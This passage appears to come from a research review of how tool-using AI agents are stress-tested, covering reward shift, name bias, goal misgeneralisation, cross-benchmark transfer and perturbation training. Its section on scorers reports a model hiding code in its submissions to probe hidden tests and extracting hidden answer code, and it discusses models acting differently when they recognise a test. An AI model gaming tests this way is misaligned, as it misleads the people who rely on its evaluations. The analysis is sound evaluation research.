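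The number of turns is the least certain cause. Tian and colleagues reported that more turns did little for agents that already had many, as did Liu, Lin and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues allowed only one turn after the fault, which probably increased the 29-point loss they measured. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these studies gave the same model the same fault with one turn and with several.

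## Changed reward signals

A timeout or a renamed tool makes a task harder to carry out without changing the best result for the shop, whereas a changed reward can alter which result is best. The term "reward shift" can refer to four different situations, only two of which change the reward function, R.

Suppose the shop's ordinary refund tool is free and takes three days, while its instant refund tool costs $5 per use.

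| What goes wrong or changes | Example | Does R change? |
|---|---|---|
| The true objective | The shop begins to value speed more than low fees | Yes |
| The cost of an action | The payment provider cuts the instant fee from $5 to $1 | Yes |
| The information about costs | The provider renames the $5 tool "refund_budget" | No |
| The scorer | The test gives full marks for either refund, although the shop pays the fee | No |

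When the information is misleading, the best choice is the same as before, and the agent has to not be fooled by the name. When the scorer ignores the fee, the score doesn't match the shop's objective from the start, even if nothing in the environment changes, and only the tester can fix it.

Liu and colleagues use the term "reward gap" for several of these situations, including costs left out of the score and misleading tool names. They also propose tests with hidden fees, which are fair only if the agent can discover the fee, for example by requesting a quote before it pays.

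### When the right choice reverses

Let w be what each day of delay costs the shop in complaints and lost customers. The total cost of a refund is the fee plus w times the number of days, so the ordinary refund costs 3w and the instant one costs $5. The instant refund is better when 3w > $5, or when a day's delay costs more than about $1.67.

For most of the year, w is $0.50, so the ordinary refund costs $1.50 and is the right choice. In December, customers need their money for other presents, and w rises to $4. The ordinary refund now costs $12, so the instant one is better. Only the objective has changed, while the tools' names, descriptions, fees and speeds are the same.

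An agent that always picks the free tool falls from 100% accuracy to zero, and each of its December refunds costs the shop $7 more than necessary. If w had risen only to $1.70, the extra cost would have been ten cents per refund, but the agent's accuracy under pass-or-fail scoring would still have been zero. Recording the extra cost as well as the accuracy avoids exaggerating such small losses.

The December test is fair only if the agent knows about the new priority or can find out. If the change doesn't appear in its instructions, messages or tools, the agent can only guess, as it would with a stale record that looks current. The shop could add the new priority to its refund policy, or the customer could write that she needs the money tonight. A tool that looks up current priorities would also work if the agent has a reason to consult it.

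A good test would run each task under both objectives and give credit only if the agent chooses correctly both times. An agent that always picks the free tool would choose correctly in half of the runs but earn no credit. The tester should also vary which tool comes first and which has the more attractive name, so that an agent can't score well by favoring a position or a name.

None of the agent benchmarks described so far makes this comparison. Gaia2's adaptability scenarios and the grid game by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka come close, but neither isolates the effect of a changed objective, so there is little evidence on how well language-model agents follow an objective that changes. The large "reward" losses in AgentRobustBench are not evidence of this either.

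### What AgentRobustBench changes

The reward category in AgentRobustBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests how agents handle information about costs. It has six types of perturbation, three about price and three about response time. In each, the tool list gains an entry that competes with the original tool:

- In two types, the competitor's name ends in "_Budget" or "_Fast", which suggests efficiency.
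- In two others, the name has a neutral ending, "_1".
- In the last two, the added entry has an abbreviated name and becomes the only accepted answer.

In the published examples of the first four types, a request such as "Please use a cost-effective option" or "Please use the quickest method" is also added to the user's message, but the original tool is still the accepted answer. An agent therefore passes if it ignores the request and calls the original tool, and fails if it tries to save the user money but judges the tools by name. These tests can show that a name misleads an agent, but not whether the agent adjusts its choice to what the user wants, because the right choice never changes.

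Zhou and colleagues report that the main failure is "name bias", in which the model picks a tool whose name suggests efficiency even though its description lists a higher cost. Their one detailed example for this category, the question about Brazil's capital, illustrates this poorly because neither tool's name suggests that it is cheap or fast.

The scores for each type are better evidence. The table shows, in percentage points, the average loss across all 21 models and the loss for o4-mini, the only commercial model.

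| Tool names | Price, all models | Time, all models | Price, o4-mini | Time, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's name suggests efficiency | 35 | 37 | 10 | 14 |
| Competitor's name is neutral | 25 | 26 | 16 | 13 |
| Abbreviated name becomes the answer | 57 | 54 | 60 | 60 |

An efficient-sounding name adds about 10 points to the average loss compared with a neutral one. Both versions share the same clean baseline and apparently the same 102 tasks, so this comparison avoids the imperfect pairing that makes the total losses hard to interpret. In the price tests, 18 of the 21 models lost more with the efficient-sounding name. The three exceptions were o4-mini and the two models that Zhou and colleagues trained on perturbations of this kind.

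Name bias is therefore probably real in small open models. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B, which lost 41 points in the price test with the suggestive name and 12 with the neutral one. However, the competitor in the published examples of the suggestive types has a neutral name, "AddAgenda_1", so the data may not match the description of the types everywhere.

The published loss for o4-mini in this category is 33 points, more than in any other. Its average loss is about 13 points on the four types that keep the original answer key, less than half of its 28-point loss from tool errors. Most of its apparent weakness comes from the two types with a doubtful answer key, so it would be wrong to conclude that misleading cost information is the hardest problem for every kind of model.

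Training on perturbed examples also seems mainly to reduce name bias. When the names were suggestive, the 3-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained this way was right about 23 percentage points more often than the one trained on clean examples. The improvement was about 10 points with neutral names and 6 with abbreviated ones.

### Misleading text or a changed reward?

This category could reasonably be classed as an observation or tool shift. The agent reads an advertised price as text in the same list as every other tool description, and adding a competitor changes the set of available tools. The scorer checks for one accepted call and deducts nothing for money or time spent, so by the definitions of the decision process, the reward function R has not changed in the four types that keep the original answer.

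Zhou and colleagues partly accept this, and their formal description places the misleading information inside the observation. They use the label because the reward in a deployed system may depend on cost and speed as well as correctness, and an agent has to learn about cost and speed from text. Their categories therefore sort some changes by what the text is about, not only by where it enters the loop.

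The cited bug reports support the critics. One describes a database tool whose misleading description caused it to return every record instead of a filtered list. Another describes nine similar tools with vague descriptions, which the developers fixed by adding notes on when not to use each one. None of the reports describes a changed price or a new response time. Across the whole benchmark, four perturbation types lack an exact match among the reports, and three of them belong to the reward category.

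A training experiment gives some support for treating reward changes as a separate category. Zhou and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on equal-sized sets, each with 1,881 distinct perturbed examples. One set contained changed observations and tools, such as typos and duplicate tools, and the other also contained changed cost information. Accuracy on the reward tests was 18.8% for a model with clean training, 23.0% for the model trained on the first set, and 30.3% for the model trained on the second. The first set therefore improved accuracy by only 4.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the second.

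The experiment shows that cost information deserves its own training examples, but not that it belongs to the reward channel. Less of the skill carried over to misleading prices than we might expect if they were just another observation or tool problem, but a model usually improves most on the exact kinds of example it has practised, even within one channel. A useful comparison would be to leave a single type of observation change, such as typos, out of training and measure how much of the skill carries over to it.

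A separate label is still useful to developers because misleading prices and typos may need different fixes. For instance, a scaffold could replace each tool's advertised price with the average amount on recent invoices. But the category does not test changed objectives, so its losses should not count as evidence that agents handle them badly.

### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Older research on video games offers an explanation of how a misleading cue can come to control behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills when conditions change but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the goal the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective. The two objectives can look identical during training and differ later.

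Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 when it touches a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right. In the test, it can be anywhere the agent can reach. Trained agents crossed the test levels competently, but ran past the coin and continued to the right end. Moving right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was probably easier to learn.

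The coin is worth 10 in both training and testing, so the reward function stays the same. The link between the reward and a cue, the right-hand end of the level, changes. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore not a reward shift in any of the four senses, although it can look like one because the agent behaves as if it had a different reward.

Low reward alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because it may simply have lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in a run. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal:

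p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each possible reward function R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce this trajectory. For the other explanation, p_dev(τ) is the corresponding sum over policies that have no goal. By this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

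Suppose a mouse in an open grid takes ten steps straight to the upper right corner and ignores a piece of cheese. A mouse that picks one of four directions at random at each step would take this path with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose a mouse with a goal has a one in a thousand chance of having the goal "reach that corner", and a mouse with that goal takes this path one time in ten. That goal alone contributes one in ten thousand to p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the mouse has a goal. The path is therefore at least a hundred times more probable if the mouse has a goal than if it moves at random. Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a simple grid world. In larger games the calculation is impractical, so they judged the goal from behaviour.

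Their other games separate different kinds of cue:

- A mouse that always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

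The yellow line test raises the same question of fairness as the unannounced December policy. In training, "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" always earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn which one the designers meant. It chose the gem, which shows a preference for colour over shape, but that choice is an error only if the designers meant the line. The coin test is less unfair because people would readily guess that a coin is the goal.

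More varied training supplies the missing information. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The maze needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until that region was quite large. The 16 games' endless levels had not prevented the problem, because new layouts do not help if the coin is always in the same place.

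Another approach lets the agent learn from the new levels without being told its score. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") corrected the agent's goal in this way. An ordinary agent scored 3.63% above the baseline, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and got stuck less often. According to the paper, it is less likely that the agent was partly seeking the coin, since it still ran straight past it.

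Name bias in tool-using agents resembles these results. A tool called "budget" is usually cheap, so the name is a good cue until a provider gives it to an expensive tool. But the evidence that the agents learned a wrong goal is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues score a single call, and one wrong call could equally reflect a careless reading of the list or a lasting preference for efficient-sounding names. They also don't control what most of their models saw in training, whereas the game researchers chose every training level. A longer task could provide better evidence, for example if an agent kept planning around the "budget" tool after its invoices had shown the higher price.

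### When the scorer misses the objective

A scorer can reward behaviour that its designers never wanted. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the score varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how such behaviour was treated.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected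 answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

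Every row covers the same model and the same attempts. The ranking of models also depends on the rule. Transformer points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

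Discarding the attempts that involved cheating can misstate an agent's ability, as a smaller, invented example shows. An agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 45%, and counting it as success gives 65%. If the agent had been unable to cheat, it might have solved any number of those 20 tasks, so its true ability lies between the two figures. Discarding them gives 45/80, or 56%, which is right only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard, 56% is too high. In METR's data, discarding the attempts left no results for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

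Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring reliability, because a developer who asked for working code did not get it. The same rule may underestimate what a model could do if it tried honestly.

Cheating can also create a false robustness gap. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly in both the clean and perturbed runs. In the clean run, it passes another 20 by reading a file that contains the answers. The perturbation renames that file, so the agent can no longer cheat this way. If the cheated passes count, the score falls from 80% to 60%, and the tester concludes that renamed files confuse the agent. If they are excluded, the score is 60% in both runs.

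The opposite error is also possible. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often models cheat, so a paraphrase could lead an agent to cheat more and raise its score. To separate these effects, a tester has to apply the same rule in both conditions and report the rate of cheating in each.

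## Whether a stress-test score carries over to other conditions

Even a carefully measured robustness gap is specific to the tasks, scaffold and perturbations used in the test. The online shop will use its agent on other tasks and meet other faults. Before it relies on a published score, it needs to know whether an agent whose performance drops little in one test also holds up under other conditions.

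### Other environments

*AgentPerturb* gives the most direct evidence because it tested ten models with the same 12 families of perturbation on two benchmarks, using 25 tasks from each. The table lists the models from smallest to largest relative loss on APEX-Agents.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean score | APEX-Agents, relative loss | Toolathlon, clean score | Toolathlon, relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
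| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
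| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |

Every model scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks. The published average losses, 21.8% and 26.4%, are the relative drops from the average clean score to the average perturbed score. Averaging each model's relative loss instead gives about 22% and 30%.

The models' order on one benchmark is almost unrelated to their order on the other. The rank correlation between the two columns of losses is about 0.05, where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means the reverse order.

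Chance may hide a real relationship, though. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks. If it had solved three, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%, and it would have tied with Qwen3.8-Max instead of coming last. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. The scoring also differs, since APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon does not. The results are a good reason not to assume that a ranking from one environment holds in another, but they don't show that robustness is entirely specific to each environment.

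The most harmful perturbations also differed between the two benchmarks for the five models with detailed results on both. On APEX-Agents, several changes to procedures and several kinds of redundant text did similar damage. On Toolathlon, leaving information out of the user's request did far more damage than any other perturbation.

Within one set of tasks, sensitivity to one perturbation predicts sensitivity to others. *AgentPerturb* compared losses in score on 75 model-task pairs, after adjusting for the model and its clean score. The average correlation was 0.45 between perturbation families that change the same target, such as the user's request, and 0.37 between families that make the same type of change, such as deleting information. It was 0.39 between families that share neither. The paper concludes that the place of a change matters more than its type, but the confidence interval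 for the difference of 0.08 starts at zero. Unreliability on the original tasks may also explain part of the overall correlation. A model with a modest chance of solving a task will fail many versions of it, whatever the tester changed, and one clean run can't distinguish such a task from one the model always solves.

Small differences in an edit can also change the result. *AgentPerturb* compared 67 tool edits on one model, Hunyuan-3-High. False descriptions lowered success by 21 points, compared with 4 points for adding a fake tool and 5 for removing a real one. In one example, the new description of a file-reading tool wrongly limited it to certain file types. An agent relying on this description may never try the tool on other files, so it gets no error message showing that the description is wrong. The evidence is thin, since 21 points is a net loss of four tasks out of 19. Still, Zhou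 and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues found only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions or made them vaguer. An agent's score on reworded descriptions is therefore weak evidence of how it handles false ones.

### Costs and unnoticed errors

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how much their recovery costs. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens per successful run under perturbation, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median number of tokens per successful run hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. For example, if nine successful runs use 100,000 tokens each and a tenth repeats the same steps and uses 830,000, the mean is 73% higher than 100,000 but the median is still 100,000. A developer could avoid most of this extra cost by stopping runs that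 exceed a set token limit, but this would also stop some runs that would have succeeded later.

*AgentPerturb* also examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the clean version. In 27, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed passing doubt, and in the remaining one it stated a problem but gave up without asking the user or rereading its sources. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a wrong value and using it in later steps.

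One published failure, from a different part of the analysis, shows how this can happen. The agent had to decide whether a company's published profit forecast required an additional filing with the US financial regulator. The perturbed plan directed it to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. The agent correctly worked out that the rule covered only completed periods, but then deferred to a lawyer's draft memo and answered that a filing was required, without ever opening the final version.

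The audit covers only part of the model's loss. Twenty of the 30 failures were on Toolathlon and account for the model's whole drop there. The other ten could lower the model's APEX-Agents average over 300 perturbed runs by at most 3.3 points, but that average fell by 41. Most of the loss probably came from work that earned partial credit, which the audit leaves out. It also leaves out the successful runs, so it can't show whether agents that notice a problem recover more often.

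### Stronger models

More capable models tended to lose less performance in *AgentPerturb* when the environment changed. The paper measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. In the published figures, the rank correlation between capability and robustness was about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.65 with ten models. The three most capable models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much on average as the other seven.

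Individual models can fall far from this trend. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents, while their losses on Toolathlon were almost the same. The index scores also match the tested models only roughly, because they are the highest published for each model family and may come from a setting that allows more reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues looked at size instead of capability and found no steady improvement with size. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for the three model families they tested from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

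| Family | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Gap, changed reward information | Gap, tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 67% | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 75% | 46 | 25 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 75% | 37 | 38 |
| LoopTool | 8 billion | 71% | 43 | 30 |
| LoopTool | 32 billion | 78% | 51 | 40 |
| MUA-RL | 8 billion | 68% | 40 | 23 |
| MUA-RL | 14 billion | 63% | 33 | 20 |
| MUA-RL | 32 billion | 68% | 40 | 22 |

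The paper's text says that clean accuracy rises with size in every family and that the largest MUA-RL model has the smallest losses in its family. The table contradicts both statements, because the 14-billion-parameter MUA-RL model has the lowest clean accuracy of the three and the smallest gap in both columns. The main conclusion still holds, because no family's gaps shrink steadily as size increases. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so many of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

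Greater capability could still improve robustness, even though the gaps stay flat as model size increases. Clean accuracy differs by only 8 points between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and by less than 1 point in MUA-RL, so the larger models have little extra skill that could make them more robust. The models in *AgentPerturb* range much more widely, from 41 to 63 on the index. The reward gaps also include the two types with a doubtful answer key, which a more capable model might fail just as often. Neither study shows whether better models will make stress tests unnecessary.

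### Shifts in combination

An agent may face a confusing customer request and conflicting tool results at the same time. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of perturbations on single calls to simulated tools, running seven models on each pair at two levels of severity. On average across pairs and models, success was much lower under both perturbations together than under either alone.

| Severity | Milder perturbation alone | Harsher perturbation alone | Both together | Expected from independent effects |
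|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 89% | 62% | 45% | 56% |
| High | 72% | 29% | 20% | 22% |

Zheng and colleagues compare the combined result with the harsher perturbation alone and conclude that combinations often cause extra harm. That comparison sets too low a bar. Two unrelated problems also do more damage together than the worse one does alone, because the agent has to cope with both. If each perturbation independently removes a share of the clean successes, the expected combined success rate is

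(success under the first × success under the second) / clean success

With a clean success rate of 98%, the expected rate at medium severity is 0.89 × 0.62 / 0.98, or 56%. The observed rate is 11 points lower, so the perturbations probably made each other worse. At high severity, the observed and expected rates differ by only 2 points. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over different pairs and models.

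The two worst pairs combined competing results in the tool's output with either similar tools or a contradictory request. An agent that is unsure what the user wants will struggle to choose between two answers. In two cases, success was 8 to 11 points higher under the combination than under the harsher perturbation alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some combinations made the failure more obvious, or that the single scores were already near the floor. They don't treat the increase as improved robustness. The combined tests also had only 16 tasks per model, compared with 48 for the single ones.

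The five pairs were chosen partly so that the models' scores would differ, and combinations in which almost every run failed were left out. The averages therefore don't estimate the effect of a typical combination, but they do show that a shop can't treat an agent's worst single score as a lower limit.

### Training on perturbed tasks

A developer can improve an agent's robustness score by training it on perturbed tasks. The improvement will carry over to unanticipated faults only if the agent has learned something more general than the cases it practised.

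In ToolRL-DR, Zhou and colleagues trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on perturbed tasks that did not include tool errors. They report that this training still closed about 27% of the gap under tool errors, compared with training on clean examples. The result looks different when the comparison also includes the same model before either kind of training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with tool errors | Gap |
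|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |
| Copying clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |

Clean training made the model worse at handling tool errors. Perturbed training avoided that harm and raised accuracy with tool errors 4 points above the starting level, so some skill may have carried over, but the 27% figure overstates the gain over that level. Training on a mix of clean and perturbed examples worked just as well, with a gap of 23.2 points.

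The model trained on clean examples failed 808 of the 1,194 test cases across the six types of error. It gave up without a second call in 380 and made a wrong call in 428. The model trained on perturbed examples failed 702, giving up in about 240 and making a wrong call in 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the second model had become more persistent. That fits the counts, but their scorer rewards persistence whether or not a retry makes sense.

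Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer look at which training helps with which fault. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to copy successful runs in OpenAgent, a simulated environment with place searches and calculations. They then added perturbed runs of three kinds and measured four effects:

- Misleading name: a tool keeps a familiar name, but its new description forbids using it.
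- Redirection: a tool's reply says that it is obsolete and names a replacement.
- Reversed order: the agent now needs the second tool's output before it can call the first.
- Dead end: a necessary tool fails for good, and the agent should say that it can't finish.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the unperturbed test, in percentage points, for the first three tests. For the dead end, it gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly declined.

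| Perturbed runs added to training | Misleading name | Redirection | Reversed order | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed and reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each addition helped most on tests that resembled it. Practice with unexpected feedback almost removed the loss from redirection but taught the model almost nothing about declining a hopeless task. Some learning carried over, since practice with renamed tools also reduced the loss from reversing the order of the tools.

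Training and testing overlap in this experiment. Lv and colleagues say they generated the training perturbations without knowing which variations the test would use. However, their example of unexpected feedback is a redirection to another tool, and fatal errors with no alternative appear in both training and testing. The 99% refusal rate therefore shows that the model learned to refuse after such errors, but it is little evidence that the model would recognise a different kind of hopeless task.

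The same problem affects *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in simulated environments. Users could be ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and tools could fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results. At most half of the attempts at each task contained this noise. Whenever success with noise came within 5 points of success without it, the training software made the noise harder and more frequent.

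After training with noise, the two models scored on average about 4 and 5 points higher on noisy versions of six customer-service and consumer tasks than after the same training without noise. On the clean versions, they scored 1 to 2 points higher. These gains were small but appeared in all 12 comparisons, so training with noise didn't reduce performance under ordinary conditions.

The amount of noise in training mattered. On the food-delivery tasks with noise, the smaller model scored 11.75% before any training, 13.25% after training with noise in every attempt, 16.0% after training without noise and 21.5% after the full training. Constant noise also removed most of the benefit of training on clean tasks. Zhou and colleagues didn't see this loss when they replaced every clean example with a noisy one, perhaps because their examples were single calls with a known answer. In a long noisy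 task, a model may succeed too rarely to learn from its successes.

The noisy test, AgentNoiseBench by Wang and colleagues, disturbs the same two sources, users and tools, in many of the same ways. Several researchers worked on both papers. The tasks were new to the trained models, but the kinds of noise were largely familiar, so the gains don't show how the models would handle a renamed parameter or a changed fee.

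Testers can address this by leaving whole families of perturbation out of training. If an agent has practised with one timeout message and the test uses another, it may only have learned to repeat a call whenever a reply mentions a timeout. In a harder test, the agent trains on typos, renamed tools and changed prices, and first encounters a timeout during the test. Repeating this with a different family left out each time shows how much of the improvement depends on practice with the tested fault. For example, when Zhou and colleagues left changed reward information out of training, only a little over a third of the improvement on that perturbation remained. The remaining improvement is a better guide than the full improvement to how an agent will handle faults that testers did not anticipate.

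### Failures in real use

None of these five studies compares its scores with failures in live use, so none can show that a better robustness score means fewer failures for customers. Zheng and colleagues expect their general findings, including the importance of tool outputs, to hold for live services, but not their exact success rates, because live services add logins, rate limits, lasting side effects and error messages that vary between suppliers.

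A shop could test for itself whether stress-test scores predict results on live requests. Suppose two agents each complete 82% of requests without faults, and a stress test predicts 70% and 78% when the return tool times out. The shop assigns live requests to the two agents at random and audits the results. If one request in ten meets a timeout, the predicted difference over all requests is only 0.8 points, and each agent would need about 19,000 audited requests before that difference was twice its standard error. Among requests with a timeout, the predicted difference is 8 points, and each agent would need only about 240 such requests to reach the same threshold. The shop should therefore record which fault each request met as well as whether it succeeded.

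An agent may behave differently in a test because the model recognises it as one. If an absurd tool result leads the model to treat the run as a possible test and check its work more carefully, the perturbed score will be too high and the robustness gap too small. In the 30 failures that *AgentPerturb* examined, the agent never wrote that someone might have altered its inputs. This is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because the runs come from one model, all of them failed, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Replaying faults recorded from live requests would make the test harder to recognise than using invented ones.

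## Why benchmarks use the same words for different things

A shop that wants to record which fault occurred during each live request needs names for the faults, and researchers have not agreed on any. Suppose the shop's order service renames a field, so that an order lookup returns the price under "total" instead of "amount". The order, the customer's request and the correct refund stay the same.

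### One renamed field, five labels

Zhou and colleagues classify this event under transitions. One of their six tool errors is "schema drift", where a schema is the declared list of fields that a tool accepts and returns. The paper's overview describes this error as a problem with the agent's input, where the tool rejects a parameter that is no longer valid. The message that agents receive describes it as a problem with the tool's output, which does not match the declared schema. In both cases, the agent gets an error message instead of the data. In the shop example, the agent would more likely receive the price under its new name and no error message.

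Rabanser and colleagues count renamed parameters, reordered fields and new date formats as tests of environment robustness, but malformed responses as tests of fault robustness. A renamed field therefore tests environment robustness if the agent can read the reply. If the change breaks the software that reads replies for the agent, it could equally count as a test of fault robustness.

In *AgentPerturb*, the tool contract includes the fields a tool returns, so the rename makes the contract incorrect. The benchmark creates this mismatch by editing the description and leaving the working tool alone, whereas at the shop the tool changed and the description is out of date. The label also depends on how the provider updates its documentation. If the new documentation omits the field, information is missing, and if it lists both names, information is redundant.

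Gupta lists schema drift as a data fault caused by mismatched software versions and places it under fault tolerance, which Gupta separates from robustness. But the tests of individual faults cover only timeouts, rate limits and partial responses.

The renaming test by Gu and colleagues changes the names of actions rather than returned fields, but it too changes the interface without changing what the tool does.

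| Source | Label for the renamed field | What the source measures as robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Transition fault | Changes in all four channels |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Environment change | Faults, changed formats and reworded requests |
| *AgentPerturb* | Incorrect tool contract | Missing, redundant and incorrect information |
| Gupta | Data fault | Reworded requests only |
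| Gu and colleagues | Interface change | No general measure, only reliance on familiar names |

ToolRobustBench, which renames exactly this kind of field, puts it in yet another family, tool output.

These differences affect the scores. Suppose an agent keeps 96% of its clean accuracy when users reword their requests, 88% when services rename fields and 80% when tools time out. Gupta's definition of robustness covers only the 96%, while the Princeton formula averages all three and gives 0.88. A developer who compares the two published figures might conclude that one test is harsher, when both could give the same results under every condition.

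### Why the four channels are not unique

Sorting every perturbation by channel, as Liu and colleagues propose, would not settle the matter, because the mathematics allows one event to appear in several channels. In a partially observable decision process, T(s, a, s′) governs how the world changes and O(s′, a, o′) governs what the agent then observes. Nothing prevents a designer from including the latest observation in the state. The new state is the pair (s, o), and its transition function is

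T*((s, o), a, (s′, o′)) = T(s, a, s′) × O(s′, a, o′)

The agent now sees the second half of the state perfectly. Any noise that used to be in O has become part of T*.

For example, suppose the order lookup shows a delivered order as "in transit" one time in ten. In the original description, this is a changed observation because the lookup leaves the world unchanged but gives the agent the wrong status. In the new description, it is a changed transition because the text the agent has is part of the world's state. The order has arrived in either case, but with probability 0.9 the lookup moves the world to a state where the agent has the text "delivered", and with probability 0.1 to a state where the agent has the text "in transit".

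The agent receives the same texts with the same probabilities under both descriptions. Every policy therefore earns the same expected reward, the robustness gap is the same, and no experiment on the agent could show which description is right.

Changes to tools can also be classified in more than one way. A language model acts by writing text, and it can write any text at any time. If the set of actions is all possible texts, renaming a tool doesn't change that set. It changes what happens when the model writes the old name, which is a change in transitions. A schema change, like an outage, can also fit more than one category. Zhou and colleagues classify it as a change in transitions, but their hidden state includes how every tool works, so a service that adopts a new schema has also changed the state.

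The choice of label can change a headline result. Two of Zhou and colleagues' perturbation types give the correct tool an abbreviated name. The benchmark counts them as changes to reward information, but they would fit at least as well as changes to tools. Models lost an average of about 55 points on these two types and about 31 on the other four reward types. The published average for all six is about 41, because it counts every test case equally and the two types have more cases than the others. If the two types were counted as tool changes, the loss for reward information would fall to about 31 points and the loss for tools would rise from 15 to about 25, shrinking the difference from 26 points to about 6.

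The labels therefore describe where the designer intervened rather than what the agent experiences, which depends on whether it gets an error message, how long the change lasts and whether another tool can do the job.

### Why engineers still want the labels

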